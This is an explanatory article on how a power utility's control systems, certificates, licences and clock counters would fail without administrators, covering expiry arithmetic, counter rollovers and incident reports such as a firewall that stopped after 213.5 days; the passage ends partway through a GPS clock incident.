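# How Long Utility Software, Certificates and Control Systems Work Without Human Administrators

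## What the digital side of a power utility does and what administrators do for it

An electric utility generates power, moves it over high-voltage transmission lines and delivers it through local distribution networks, using equipment such as generators, transformers and circuit breakers. A second system of computers, control devices and data links measures this equipment, keeps it within its limits and lets a few people in a control centre operate a whole region's grid. Engineers call the part of this system that acts on physical equipment operational technology (OT). The servers, logins and databases are like those of any large office and are called information technology (IT).

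Administrators keep this software running by renewing certificates (signed files that tie a cryptographic key to a name and are valid only between two dates), extending licences, correcting clocks, restarting servers and replacing disks. An unattended system has nobody to do this work, so some part of it eventually stops. The physical plant would stop too, for lack of fuel, parts or repair. Whether the digital side fails before the plant, and whether an AI could do the administrators' work, varies by device, because the electricity supply depends from second to second on some devices and hardly at all on others.

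### From the machine to the control centre

In *Do IT Cryptographic Security Controls Work for Energy Systems?*, Carlson, Gunter and colleagues sort a utility's control network into six levels. Level 0 holds the sensors and switching equipment, level 1 the protection relays, and level 2 the automation devices that gather data from them. Level 3 separates human users from machines. Level 4 holds the control-centre software, and level 5 is the guarded border with the company's office network. The need for availability is greatest at the lowest levels.

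A protection relay measures current and voltage, detects faults such as short circuits, and opens a circuit breaker within milliseconds. Power still flows without the relay, but the first fault can then destroy equipment or start a fire. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 guide to operational technology security notes that such devices in most cases have local programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. If the control centre and other higher-level systems fail, the relay keeps working with the settings in its memory. Some line differential relays are an exception because they need a shared time signal to compare the current at the two ends of a line. *Energy Sector Position, Navigation, and Time Profile* (Dagle, O'Neil and colleagues, 2021) reports that losing the signal disables this protection until the signal returns.

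At the power station, a governor does for a turbine roughly what cruise control does for a car. *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018) gives the example of a generator that supplies 100 MW at 60 Hz, the North American grid frequency. When demand rises, all the generators slow slightly and the frequency falls. The governor responds, without any communication, by opening the throttle, and output rises along a fixed line known as the droop curve. With a typical setting of 5 percent, a generator would go from zero to full output over a fall of 3 Hz, so a fall of 0.06 Hz adds 2 percent of its rated output. Supply and demand balance again, but below 60 Hz, and a plant operator or a central program has to raise the whole curve to bring the frequency back. Some generators run without droop response, but a grid needs enough generators that have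 it.

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small industrial computers, each running a fixed control program beside the machine it controls. A large station has many PLCs under a plant-wide supervisory system. Each PLC runs a control loop in which it reads a sensor, compares the value with a target called the set point, and moves a valve or switch. Each cycle lasts from milliseconds to minutes. A thermal power station cannot run for long without these loops. It can often run without the supervisory system, because each PLC keeps the last set point in memory and usually continues to use it, unless an engineer has programmed a time-out that changes the value or shuts the machine down. Problems arise later, when conditions have changed and the old set point no longer suits them.

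Remote terminal units (RTUs) in substations and plants pass readings and commands between the equipment and the control centre. Power flows without them. An RTU that loses contact with the centre can keep collecting readings and running its local functions, but nobody at the centre sees the results.

In the control centre, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects readings from remote sites and sends out commands. Operators use the energy management system (EMS), which builds on SCADA, to monitor and control a transmission grid. Its state estimator combines measurements with a model of the network to calculate the voltage at every node. Another part simulates what would happen if a given line or generator failed. Automatic generation control (AGC) adjusts selected generators every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady.

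With operators on duty, power has kept flowing through EMS outages of about an hour. NERC sets reliability standards for North American grids. Its *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) found that losses of EMS functions in those three years, which lasted a median of roughly 60 minutes, caused no loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load.

Longer gaps look worse in theory. Guttromson and colleagues assumed that every communication link fails, including telephones, but that governors, voltage regulators and under-frequency load shedding keep working. (Load shedding is the last resort, in which substation relays disconnect up to a quarter of demand in steps as the frequency falls from 59.1 to 58.3 Hz.) AGC stops, as do central redispatch (changes to how much each generator produces) and the automatic schemes that respond to particular faults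 across a wide area. Flows on the lines shift with demand through the day, and nobody can correct them. When a line reaches about 150 percent of its rating, backup relays disconnect it, as they are designed to do. Its power then moves to neighbouring lines, and the failure can spread.

To test this, Guttromson and colleagues randomly varied generator outputs by up to 15 percent in a simplified model of the western North American grid at peak demand. Lines and major transmission paths overloaded. They conclude that operators would have to cut power transfers immediately to keep the grid stable. An unattended grid would have no operators to do this. The scenario is harsher than an EMS crash alone, because data links and wide-area schemes may keep working for a while after the control centre fails.

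Historians, databases that store time-stamped plant readings for years, sit in the control centre too. Losing one costs the record and no electricity.

The control-centre software runs on top of services that any company would recognise. A directory checks who may log in, and name lookup turns a server's name into a network address. Others distribute the time, issue certificates, count licences and store backups. Most can fail without an immediate effect on the grid. Dagle and colleagues write that today's grid would keep running without GPS or other time signals, and that the main effect would be confused logs, which might make reconstructing a blackout take months instead of days. However, their table of effects includes some older communication circuits that need synchronised clocks. Without synchronised clocks, the channels for remote control and for certain protection signals become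 unavailable, so in such cases a fault in an office-type service can affect level 1.

### A reading up and a command down

Suppose an operator wants to know the current on a line. An instrument transformer in the substation scales the current down to a level a relay can measure. The relay turns it into a number, and the RTU collects the number over a local cable, sometimes through a converter box. The relay, the RTU and any converter box need the substation's battery-backed supply, and the RTU needs a correct clock if it stamps the reading with the time.

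The control centre polls its RTUs at fixed intervals; NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples. Each reply leaves through the substation's firewall, often inside an encrypted tunnel that needs a valid key or certificate, and crosses a wide-area network that usually belongs to another company. It then passes through the control centre's firewall to the SCADA server, which needs free disk space, a working operating system and, for many products, a valid licence. The display program on the operator's desk may use name lookup to find the server. The operator must log in to see the reading, and the login depends on the directory. Copies of the reading also go to the historian and the state estimator.

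A command to open a breaker travels the other way. The operator selects the breaker, SCADA checks that this user may operate it, and the command travels back through the same firewalls, tunnel and network to the RTU. The RTU energises a small circuit, the breaker's mechanism moves on battery power, and the new position appears on the screen at a later poll.

Some services on this route don't have to work at every moment. An operator who logged in this morning may stay logged in after the directory fails, and a computer may keep a server's address for hours after name lookup stops. These faults can go unnoticed until somebody logs out or a server restarts, and then several appear together. Routes also differ between utilities. Carlson and colleagues recommend keeping office-type encryption, with its certificate checks and name lookups, out of relays and other fixed-task devices. Two of them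 work for a company that makes relays, so they have an interest in the matter, but their figures support the recommendation. Early digital relays ran on about 40,000 lines of code, while current ones run on over 600,000, of which 7 percent directly serve protection.

### Security, view, control and power

People often say that a utility's systems "went down" when they mean one of four different things.

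- **Loss of security:** outsiders can read or alter data, or the software can no longer verify who sent a message.
- **Loss of view:** operators can no longer see the equipment.
- **Loss of control:** operators can no longer command it.
- **Loss of power:** generation stops or customers go dark.

The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 show that operators can lose security or remote control without losing power. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, describes suspicious activity inside a large heat and power plant's network between March and July 2025, including unauthorised access to data. This was a loss of security, but the report describes no loss of view, control or power in those months. On 29 December, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, disabling RTUs. The grid operators lost communication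 with the sites and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating, even in two cases where the attackers also disabled protection and control relays.

At a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 residents, however, CERT Polska (2026) reported in August that the attack shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. The joint production of heat and electricity stopped. A steam plant stops generating power without continuous control of its water treatment, pumps and valves, whereas a wind turbine needs little from its grid connection point beyond the connection itself. The Polish cases are evidence of what happens when a given digital layer fails, but not of how soon it would fail unattended, because attacks break many devices within hours and neglect breaks them one at a time.

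The four can also follow one another. NIST describes a possible sequence that starts when a utility loses the microwave network that carries its SCADA traffic. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit could go offline, and a substation would then lose power. The resulting imbalance could spread into a wide blackout.

Staff normally interrupt such a chain. FERC and NERC (2017), the US federal energy regulator and the reliability body, found that every utility in a joint study could still carry out its plan for restoring the grid after a blackout without SCADA or EMS. For *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), the North American Transmission Forum asked utilities what they would need most if they lost both systems for days across several regions. Voice links ranked first, and sending people to substations to read instruments and relay instructions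 ranked seventh of eleven. The forum calls this role the "human remote terminal unit" and adds that nobody could sustain it indefinitely. Both findings are reassuring about software failure in a staffed utility, but they are much weaker evidence about an unattended one, where the fallback disappears along with the administrators.

### The recurring work

Administrators maintain the systems that operators use to run the grid. They work mostly on the upper levels. Carlson and colleagues describe relays and similar devices as running automatically for long periods without human interaction, while SCADA computers receive frequent software updates. NIST puts the lifetime of typical IT components at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. NERC urges utilities to maintain network devices on a planned schedule and to test backup power routinely, but lets them choose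 the intervals.

| Task | Typical interval | Keyboard or visit |
|---|---|---|
| Check alarms, logs and free disk space | Daily, by common practice | Keyboard |
| Back up servers | Daily to weekly, by common practice | Keyboard |
| Restart a failed program or server | When it fails | Keyboard; visit if remote access is down |
| Renew certificates and licences | Before each end date | Keyboard |
| Manage accounts and passwords | When staff change, and as company policy requires | Keyboard |
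| Test and install software updates | Often for servers, rarely for field devices | Keyboard; visit if a device does not restart |
| Correct the time source | When devices raise an alarm | Keyboard; visit for a broken antenna or receiver |
| Update the grid model in the EMS | When lines or substations change | Keyboard |
| Test backup generators and batteries | On a routine each utility sets | Visit |
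| Replace failed disks, fans and power supplies | When they fail | Visit |
| Replace servers and network equipment | 3–5 years (NIST) | Visit |
| Service relays by hand | Often not before year 12 (Carlson and colleagues) | Visit |
| Replace RTUs, PLCs and other OT | 10–15 years or more (NIST) | Visit |
| Change cryptographic keys in field devices | Typically never (Carlson and colleagues) | Keyboard or visit |

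Most of the frequent tasks need only a keyboard, which makes them natural candidates for an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Site visits are rarer but require physical work and spare parts, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems could ever handle them without people. A remote task can also become a site visit. If the firewall that admits remote users fails, someone has to drive to the site to restart a server behind it. Even today, administrators can't do some of the keyboard work themselves. NIST notes that sometimes only one vendor supports an OT product, and that a utility can lose that support by installing other companies' software without the vendor's acknowledgement.

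## Expiry dates and clock limits that can be calculated in advance

Some of this work has deadlines that anyone can look up or calculate. Certificates and subscription licences have expiry dates, and a clock counter reaches its largest value after a fixed time. The effects of reaching these dates and limits are harder to predict, because some software keeps working when a check fails (it "fails open") and some stops working (it "fails closed").

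### What happens when software checks a certificate

Suppose a SCADA server opens an encrypted link to a substation gateway using TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages. The gateway sends its certificate, signed by a certificate authority, the organisation or server that issued it.

The SCADA server first checks the signatures. An intermediate authority usually signs the gateway's certificate, and a root authority signs the intermediate's. The server must be able to trace this chain to a root certificate already in its list of trusted roots. It then checks the dates on the certificates in the chain against its own clock. An expired intermediate certificate blocks the connection even if the gateway's own certificate has years left, and many programs treat an expired root the same way. The name in the gateway's certificate must also match the device the server meant to reach. If any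 of these checks fails or can't be completed, the server normally refuses the connection.

Revocation is less predictable than expiry. If a thief copies a device's key, the authority revokes the certificate before its end date by adding its serial number to a signed revocation list. The list has its own expiry date, after which software should fetch a newer one. Many authorities also answer online queries about individual certificates. If neither the list nor an answer arrives, browsers usually load the page anyway, which is called failing open. Stricter programs fail closed, meaning they refuse the connection. OpenVPN, a common remote-access program, can check its users against a revocation list, and once that list expires, the program rejects every user, including those with valid certificates.

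The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the rules for public certificates. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues for shorter certificate lifetimes on the grounds that revocation services are inconsistent, while the enforcement of end dates is "incredibly reliable". This description of end dates is credible for browsers, because the Forum's members write much of the software that enforces them, but control software varies more.

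In a system that requires a current certificate revocation list, that list may be the first thing to expire. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* require a public authority to publish a new list for server certificates at least every seven days, or every four if some of its certificates lack a pointer to the online query service. Lists for the authorities' own certificates must be published at least every 12 months. Microsoft's certificate server, which many companies use as a private authority, publishes a full list weekly by default and needs no human help while it runs. If it stops, a system that requires a current list can fail within days, even if its certificates are valid for ten years.

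TLS doesn't recheck certificates by itself once a link is open, so a link can stay open after its certificate expires. The expiry takes effect when the two ends reconnect after a restart or a network fault. An expired certificate can therefore go unnoticed for weeks, until an interruption that would have lasted a few seconds cuts the link permanently.

### Public certificates and automatic renewal

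A public certificate is one whose root comes with ordinary browsers and operating systems. The Forum's first rules allowed these certificates to last 60 months. By 2025 the limit was 398 days, and the April 2025 ballot lowers it in steps. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the change, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five authorities abstained.

| Issue date | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the check that the applicant controls the domain |
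|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

A certificate's maximum lifetime depends on its date of issue, according to PKI Solutions' *CAB Forum Certificate Validity Updates 2025*, so a 398-day certificate issued on 14 March 2026 remains valid until April 2027. The CA/Browser Forum also allows short-lived certificates, which last up to seven days and need no revocation list. These would expire within a week at an unattended site that couldn't renew them.

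The main reason for shortening certificate lifetimes is to limit how long an outdated certificate can do harm. A certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, but domain names can later change owners and keys can leak. The Forum lists more reliable automation as a side benefit.

A certificate can also be revoked before it expires. The Forum's rules require an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours for some faults and within five days for others. These faults include the authority's own mistakes, such as issuing a certificate that breaks the rules. With no staff to replace the revoked certificate, a utility would lose the service for every user whose software checks for revocation.

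These limits apply only to certificates for servers reachable over the internet, not to those issued by a company's internal certificate authority. At a utility, they affect the customer website and perhaps the portal where staff and vendors log in from outside, but most of the control network can avoid them. The portal matters because an AI agent working from outside the utility might well connect through it.

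With a 47-day lifetime, each certificate would need about eight manual renewals a year. Most organisations will automate the job, usually with ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment), an open protocol. A client program on the utility's server registers with the certificate authority and orders a certificate for a domain name. The authority replies with a random value, which the client must put in a file on the website or in the domain's DNS records (DNS is the internet's name lookup system). The authority then checks for the value from several places on the internet. If it finds the value, the client sends a request with a new public key and downloads the certificate, and a script loads it into the web server. Many clients run once or twice a day and renew a certificate when about a third of its lifetime remains.

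A normal renewal needs no action from utility staff, but it depends on several other steps. The certificate authority must read the DNS records that state which authorities may issue certificates for the domain. Since March 2026 it must also verify DNS signatures for domains that use them, and it may not issue a certificate if verification fails. Somebody must keep paying for the domain name. The web server must load the new certificate, because a program can keep using the old one from memory until it restarts. From 2029, domain checks can be reused for only 10 days, so practically every renewal will need a new one.

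ACME also needs a certificate authority that is still operating. The Forum's rules require authorities to be able to respond to revocation requests around the clock, and a root authority may sign something only when an authorised person orders it, at a key ceremony that needs people. ACME therefore moves work from the utility's administrators to the authority's. Renewal could go on for years if only the utility has no staff, but if the authority has none either, certificates can't be renewed once it fails and will expire at the end of their terms.

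### How soon the first certificate runs out

Take n certificates with the same lifetime L, and assume that their ages are spread evenly between zero and L when the administrators leave. The chance that one certificate is still valid after t days is 1 − t/L. The chance that all of them are still valid is (1 − t/L)^n. Integrating this from 0 to L gives the average time until the first expiry:

L / (n + 1)

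With 50 certificates, each valid for 200 days, the first expires after 200/51 days on average, or about 3.9 days. It expires within 2.8 days in half of all cases and within nine days in 90% of cases. The 25th certificate expires after 98 days on average.

This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that staff renew each certificate on its last day. If they renew 30 days early, every certificate has at least 30 days left when they leave, and the average time to the first expiry rises to 30 + 170/51, or about 33 days. Automatic clients that renew with a third of the lifetime remaining replace a 47-day certificate when it has about 16 days left. If renewal stops for all certificates at once, each lasts another 16 to 47 days. For n certificates with lifetime L, the average time to the first expiry is then L/3 + (2L/3)/(n + 1).

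| Lifetime | First of 50 expires, renewal on the last day | First of 50 expires, renewal with a third left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 3.9 days | 69 days |
| 100 days | 2.0 days | 35 days |
| 47 days | 0.9 days | 16 days |

When renewal is automated, the number of certificates hardly affects the margin, nearly all of which is the third of a certificate's lifetime held in reserve. Reducing the maximum lifetime from 200 to 47 days therefore cuts an unattended site's margin by more than three-quarters.

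The formula also treats every certificate as equally important. If only five of the 50 protect links that operators need for view or control, the first important expiry comes after 200/6, or about 33 days, without early renewal. The formula also assumes that the dates are independent. A contractor who installs a whole substation in one week creates certificates that will expire within a week of each other. The first failure then usually comes later than the formula predicts, but the rest follow almost immediately.

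### Certificates inside control systems

A utility that runs its own certificate authority can choose how long its certificates last. Microsoft's certificate server issues one-year certificates to ordinary computers by default, and they renew automatically six weeks before they expire. If that server fails permanently, the existing certificates last another 42 to 365 days, and in a group of 50, the first expires after about 48 days. These figures apply only where the software accepts an outdated revocation list.

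SCADA programs, PLCs and historians often exchange data through OPC UA, an industrial protocol in which each program has its own certificate and a list of the partners it accepts. Many products create a self-signed certificate at installation, with a lifetime chosen by the vendor that may be one year or more than ten. The OPC UA specification lets administrators suppress some certificate errors, including an expired date, but never a bad signature. The same expired certificate can therefore stop the data at one site and cause only a log warning at another, so predicting the effect requires knowing the site's settings as well as the expiry date.

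IEC 62351 is a family of standards that adds security, including TLS and certificates, to the protocols between control centres, RTUs and substation equipment. Adopting it helps protect a utility against forged commands, but also introduces expiry dates at levels that previously had none. Carlson and colleagues object to this burden, among others. They write that changing the keys of encrypting gateways is difficult even for trained staff, and often means coordinating across regions and warning SCADA operators of downtime. They recommend that relays, if they need cryptography at all, use simple protocols that can run for at least 10 to 15 years without an upgrade.

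Another solution is a certificate that never expires. X.509, the standard certificate format, requires an end date, so engineers use 31 December 9999 to mean "none". IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for device identity, recommends that date for the certificate installed at the factory by the manufacturer. IEEE 2030.5, which utilities use to communicate with solar inverters and batteries in homes and businesses, also specifies device certificates with no practical end date. It doesn't use revocation lists either. To stop accepting a device, a utility removes it from its own list of permitted devices.

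Such a certificate can't cause a loss of view or control by expiring. It does make theft worse, since a stolen key works until somebody edits the list, and at an unattended utility nobody would. For equipment that has to run alone, a system that may become insecure without anyone noticing still seems clearly better to me on availability grounds than one that will certainly stop on a known date without maintenance. The case weakens only where a forged command could itself cause an outage.

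### The Secure Boot certificates of 2011

In 2026 a set of certificates in almost every Windows computer expired, and the computers kept starting. Secure Boot, a check that runs before the operating system, uses these certificates. The firmware, software built into the computer's main board, verifies the startup program's signature against certificates in its own memory. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) lists the expiry dates of the 2011 set. The certificate that authorises changes to the lists of accepted and banned startup software expired on 24 June 2026. The one for other companies' startup software, which most Linux systems depend on, expired on 27 June, and the one for Windows itself on 19 October.

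According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a computer without the replacement certificates starts normally and still installs ordinary updates, but it can no longer receive fixes for the startup program or new entries in the list of banned software. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026), written five days after the last date, also reports that such computers still start. In the terms of the previous section, this is a gradual loss of security with no loss of view or control.

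The Secure Boot specification expects firmware to ignore certificates' expiry dates and check only the signatures, according to the Debian Wiki (2026), the documentation site of a Linux project. The likely reason is that the only clock available so early in startup is one that anybody can easily change, as kraxel (2025) writes in *Why?*, a reader comment on a Linux news site. A date check that relied on that clock would add little security, and a wrong clock could stop the computer from starting.

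Some computers now on sale accept only the 2023 Secure Boot certificates, and the Debian Wiki reports that they reject older startup software. A spare server could therefore refuse to start from a disk that worked in its predecessor. An update could also stop an old computer from starting, because later versions of the Linux startup program will carry only a new signature, which the computer would reject if it lacked the new certificate. Debian's installer checks for this problem before it replaces the program. Faulty firmware may also behave differently from the specification. All of these problems arise when something changes, so an untouched computer is the least exposed.

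Microsoft has confirmed that the update procedure stays the same after the certificates expire, so an administrator who returns late can still replace them. The replacements expire in 2035 and 2038.

Windows Update, the service that delivers Microsoft's patches, has a separate deadline. Its own certificates also expire, and computers need new ones to keep receiving monthly updates, according to TechSpot's *Windows PCs with outdated certificates will stop receiving security updates* (2026). Windows Forum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 May or 19 June 2027 for computers that fetch updates directly from Microsoft. A computer that misses it may lose access to the service. It would keep running but could no longer get the missing update automatically, so an administrator or an AI agent would have to install it another way.

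### Licences

The effect of an expired licence depends on the contract and on what the vendor built into the program. A perpetual licence lets the utility use one version of a program indefinitely. The utility usually also pays an annual fee for updates and support, but the program keeps running if that lapses. Much control-centre software has traditionally been licensed on these terms, which suit unattended operation well. A subscription has an end date, which the program checks against the computer's clock or through a licence server.

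| Licence | What can end it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual | No date, but often tied to one computer | Keeps running; updates and support end with the annual fee |
| Subscription | End date, or no answer from the vendor's server | Warnings, then reduced functions or a stop |
| Hardware key (a small device in a USB port) | Failure or removal of the key | Demonstration mode or a stop, at the next check |
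| Shared licences from a server on the network | Failure of that server | A grace period, then a stop or no new sessions |

A grace period is a delay that the vendor builds in so that a brief fault doesn't stop a plant. Rockwell Automation's control software, for example, generally allows seven days when it can't find a valid licence. Ignition, a widely used SCADA package, runs without a licence in a trial mode that stops after two hours unless somebody restarts it. Many companies run a server that Windows computers contact every seven days to renew their activation for 180 days. If the server disappears, the computers have between 173 and 180 days left. After that, Windows displays reminders but keeps working.

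When a control program stops for lack of a licence, PLCs and relays can usually run without it, so the equipment may keep working. Operators can no longer monitor it through the program, and they also lose remote control if the same program sends the commands.

Subscription lapses can be calculated in the same way as certificate expiries. If five annual subscriptions have random renewal dates, the first will lapse after 365/6, or about 61, days on average. An administrator can't renew a subscription unless somebody approves and makes a payment. Many perpetual licences are tied to a particular computer, and if that computer fails, the program may treat its replacement as unlicensed until the vendor issues a new licence file. Installing the replacement could therefore start a two-hour trial.

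### Counters that run out of numbers

A counter with b binary digits has 2^b values. After the largest, it returns to zero, which programmers call a rollover. Dividing 2^b by the number of ticks per day gives the number of days between rollovers.

| Counter | Number of values | Counts | Rolls over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds since the computer started | 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 | 86,400,000 a day | After 49.7 days |
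| Hundredths of a second since the device started | 2^31 = 2,147,483,648 | 8,640,000 a day | After 248.6 days |
| Network time | 2^32 | Seconds since 1 January 1900 | 7 February 2036 |
| Unix time | 2^31 | Seconds since 1 January 1970 | 19 January 2038 |
| GPS week | 2^10 = 1,024 | Weeks since 6 January 1980 | Every 19.6 years, next on 20–21 November 2038 |

A rollover does no harm if the programmer allowed for it. Suppose a program checks a millisecond counter once a second and has to poll a device when the counter reaches 4,294,967,000, which is 295 below the maximum. If one check comes just before the counter reaches that value and the next comes after it has passed zero, the condition "counter is at least 4,294,967,000" stays false for another 49.7 days, so the polling stops. A program that subtracts the time of the last poll from the current time avoids the fault, because the subtraction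 gives the right answer across the rollover.

The two counters that begin at startup are a particular risk for unattended systems. Administrators restart servers to install updates, and each restart sets the counter back to zero. If they restart every server once a month and then leave, the 49.7-day counters roll over between 20 and 50 days later, possibly for the first time in the software's life. A server that has previously run for longer than 50 days has already gone through a rollover successfully. An AI agent that still had a working connection could easily clear the fault by restarting the device.

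The calendar counters roll over later, but NIST gives control equipment a lifetime of 10 to 15 years, so some devices installed now will still be in service when that happens. Network time, which computers use to correct their clocks over a network, is probably the mildest case. Well-written software works with time differences, so a clock that is already within 68 years of the right date stays correct. Simple devices that convert the counter value directly into a date are at risk, because they would go back to 1900.

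Unix time is the internal clock of Linux and many other systems. Current servers store it in 64 bits and have no practical limit. Older small devices, databases and file formats still use 32 bits, one of them for the sign, and would jump from January 2038 to December 1901. They can fail earlier if a program handles a date past the 2038 limit. A device that converts a certificate's end date into a 32-bit number may already be unable to read a certificate that ends in 2040 or 9999.

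Substations use GPS receivers as clocks. The original GPS signal numbers the weeks with ten binary digits, so the count returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, as it did in August 1999 and April 2019. A receiver that handles this badly reports a date 1,024 weeks in the past. Manufacturers often avoid the problem by storing a base date in the firmware and assuming that the true date lies within the following 1,024 weeks. Such a receiver rolls over 19.6 years after its base date, which the owner may have no way of knowing. GPS clocks could therefore fail on dates other than November 2038, when the signal next rolls over. Newer GPS signals use 13 binary digits, enough for 157 years.

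### How fast clocks drift, and what a wrong clock breaks

A clock without an outside reference depends on its oscillator, usually a quartz crystal. Engineers state the error in parts per million, and one part per million is 0.086 seconds a day. An ordinary computer crystal might be off by 20 parts per million, which is 1.7 seconds a day or about ten and a half minutes a year. Temperature changes can increase or reduce this error.

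Some uses tolerate much larger clock errors than others. The figures below for disturbance records and control rooms come from Dagle and colleagues, and the one-microsecond goal for synchronised grid measurements is from Robertson, Fodero and colleagues.

| Use | Tolerance | Time for a 20-parts-per-million clock to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised measurements across the grid | 1 microsecond | 0.05 seconds |
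| Disturbance records | 2 milliseconds | 100 seconds |
| Most control-room applications | 100 milliseconds | 83 minutes |
| One-time login codes that change every 30 seconds | About 30 seconds | 17 days |
| Windows domain logins | 5 minutes | 174 days |
| A certificate with one day left | 1 day | 137 years |

Utilities buy better oscillators for demanding uses. Robertson and colleagues report that after losing GPS, a crystal in a temperature-controlled oven stays within one microsecond for several hours, a rubidium clock for several days and a caesium clock for several weeks. A solar storm in October 2003 cut some receivers off for 19 hours, and a rubidium clock would have stayed within a microsecond throughout. Williams, Jodrie and colleagues list stricter targets in *Maintaining Precise Time for Power System Applications*: 200 nanoseconds for one day with rubidium, and 100 nanoseconds for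 14 days with a good caesium source.

The caesium figure depends on first comparing the source with GPS for three to four weeks. Without that comparison, a source accurate to one part in a million million could drift by 1.2 microseconds in 14 days. A replacement installed after GPS has failed therefore couldn't reach the same accuracy. Clocks of this type can also go on reporting a normal GPS connection while running without it, so downstream devices get no warning until the reserve runs out.

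Line differential relays that depend on a shared time signal have a fallback if they lose it. Robertson and colleagues, most of whom work for a relay manufacturer, report that when precise time is unavailable, relay schemes switch to methods such as distance protection, which uses local measurements to estimate how far away a fault is. These methods can be slower to clear a fault, but the line stays protected. A false time signal is more dangerous than a missing one because a relay that accepts it could detect a fault where there is none and open a breaker.

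Logins in a Windows domain can fail when clocks disagree. A computer requesting access to a server sends an encrypted ticket and the current time. The server compares that time with its own clock and by default rejects a difference of more than five minutes, which prevents an attacker from recording a login and replaying it later. Domain computers normally take their time from the same server, so if that server loses its outside source, they all drift together and people can still log in. If one computer stops synchronizing with the rest, its clock reaches the five-minute limit in about six months at a drift of 20 parts per million, or in 35 days with a poor crystal that drifts at 100 parts per million.

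Clock drift alone will practically never invalidate a certificate, as the last line of the table shows, but a jump in the clock will. When a receiver's date jumps back 1,024 weeks, or a computer with a dead clock battery restarts with the date its manufacturer set, every recent certificate has a start date in the future, and software rejects it as not yet valid. A jump forward makes all of them look expired. Setting a clock back makes an expired certificate acceptable again, but this crude repair produces false timestamps and may cause logins to fail elsewhere.

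The worst case is a computer that gets its time over a connection protected by certificates. If its date is wrong, it can't check the certificate, so it can't connect to get the right date. A person would fix this by typing in the date. An AI agent could do the same if its own access to the computer didn't depend on a certificate.

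## Incident reports of certificates, licences and clocks that ran out

Expired certificates, counter limits and wrong dates have all caused working systems to fail, including some at electric utilities. In every case below, staff noticed the fault and repaired it, so the length of the outage depends on how quickly they found the cause and is a poor guide to how long the fault would have lasted without them.

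### A firewall that stopped after 213.5 days

A North American grid operator lost contact with all its remote terminal units, and could no longer monitor or control them, when a firewall between the control centre and the field stopped passing traffic. The firewall had been running for 213.5 days since its last restart. NERC's *Firewall Failure After Time Limit Exceeded*, published in August 2018, traces the fault to a security patch that contained this time limit, which nobody had known about.

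The operators called their support staff and asked neighbouring utilities for help. A manager logged in remotely and found the SCADA software running normally. An analyst then went to the site and found that the firewall was blocking traffic on its outer side. A network administrator switched to the backup firewall, but it had been running for about as long and had the same fault. The administrator restarted the backup and shut down the main firewall's outer connection, which forced traffic through the backup and restored the links. NERC does not say how long the links were down and mentions no loss of power.

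Cisco, which made the firewall, had published a warning about two months earlier. It learned of several customer outages on 29 March 2017 and urged customers on its blog to restart their devices before they reached the limit. The utility got the faulty software because it installed security patches promptly, but its staff gave Cisco's blog and technical bulletins a lower priority. Leinweber (2017), of the State Lab of Hygiene, wrote on a Cisco forum that the fault had also occurred there on 29 March. Another user dated the affected versions to roughly September 2016 or later, so the first outages came almost as soon as any device could have reached the limit. Reaching it took about seven months, which is longer than most vendors test a new version before release.

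Neither NERC nor Cisco explains why the limit was 213.5 days, but a counter rollover would fit. A 64-bit counter of picoseconds (trillionths of a second) returns to zero after 2^64 picoseconds, or 213 days, 12 hours and almost 6 minutes. Cisco (2017) puts the limit at approximately 213 days and 12 hours. The firewall also logged that it was dropping packets because they had exceeded a rate limit, and a program can't calculate a rate without measuring time. The rollover is still an inference, because Cisco describes the fault only as a bug that it introduced while fixing an earlier one.

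The backup firewall didn't help because it had been running for about as long as the main one. A spare device protects against random faults, such as a dead power supply, but not against a runtime limit that both devices reach together. If staff had restarted the two firewalls a month apart, one would still have been working when the other stopped.

At an unattended utility, the RTU links would have stayed down until something interrupted the firewalls' power. Cisco lists switching the power off and on as one way to restart the device, and each restart gives it another 213.5 days of operation. If the administrators had left at a random point in this cycle, both firewalls would have stopped after 107 days on average. A timer that restarted them alternately every few months would have prevented the failure without any AI. An AI agent could probably have fixed the failure, since remote login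 to the control centre still worked, but it would have needed permission to restart the firewalls and a reason to check how long both had been running.

Another Cisco fault, in the built-in disk of the ASA 5506 firewall, can stop the device passing traffic and would be harder to fix remotely. Cisco advises customers to update the disk's software before the firewall has run for a total of 28,224 hours, or about 3.2 years. After a failure, only switching the power off and on restores the firewall, and it fails again 1,008 hours (42 days) later. Users with valid passwords may be unable to log in while it is down, so a remote agent would need control of its power supply, for example through a network-controlled socket. Switching the power off and on once a month would also keep the firewall running.

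### A replacement clock that was 1,024 weeks behind

Replacing a broken GPS clock caused another utility to lose its view and control of the grid. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, summarises the incident for PJM, which runs the transmission grid in much of the eastern United States. One GPS clock in the utility's SCADA and EMS network had failed earlier and nobody had replaced it, which left the network with a single point of failure.

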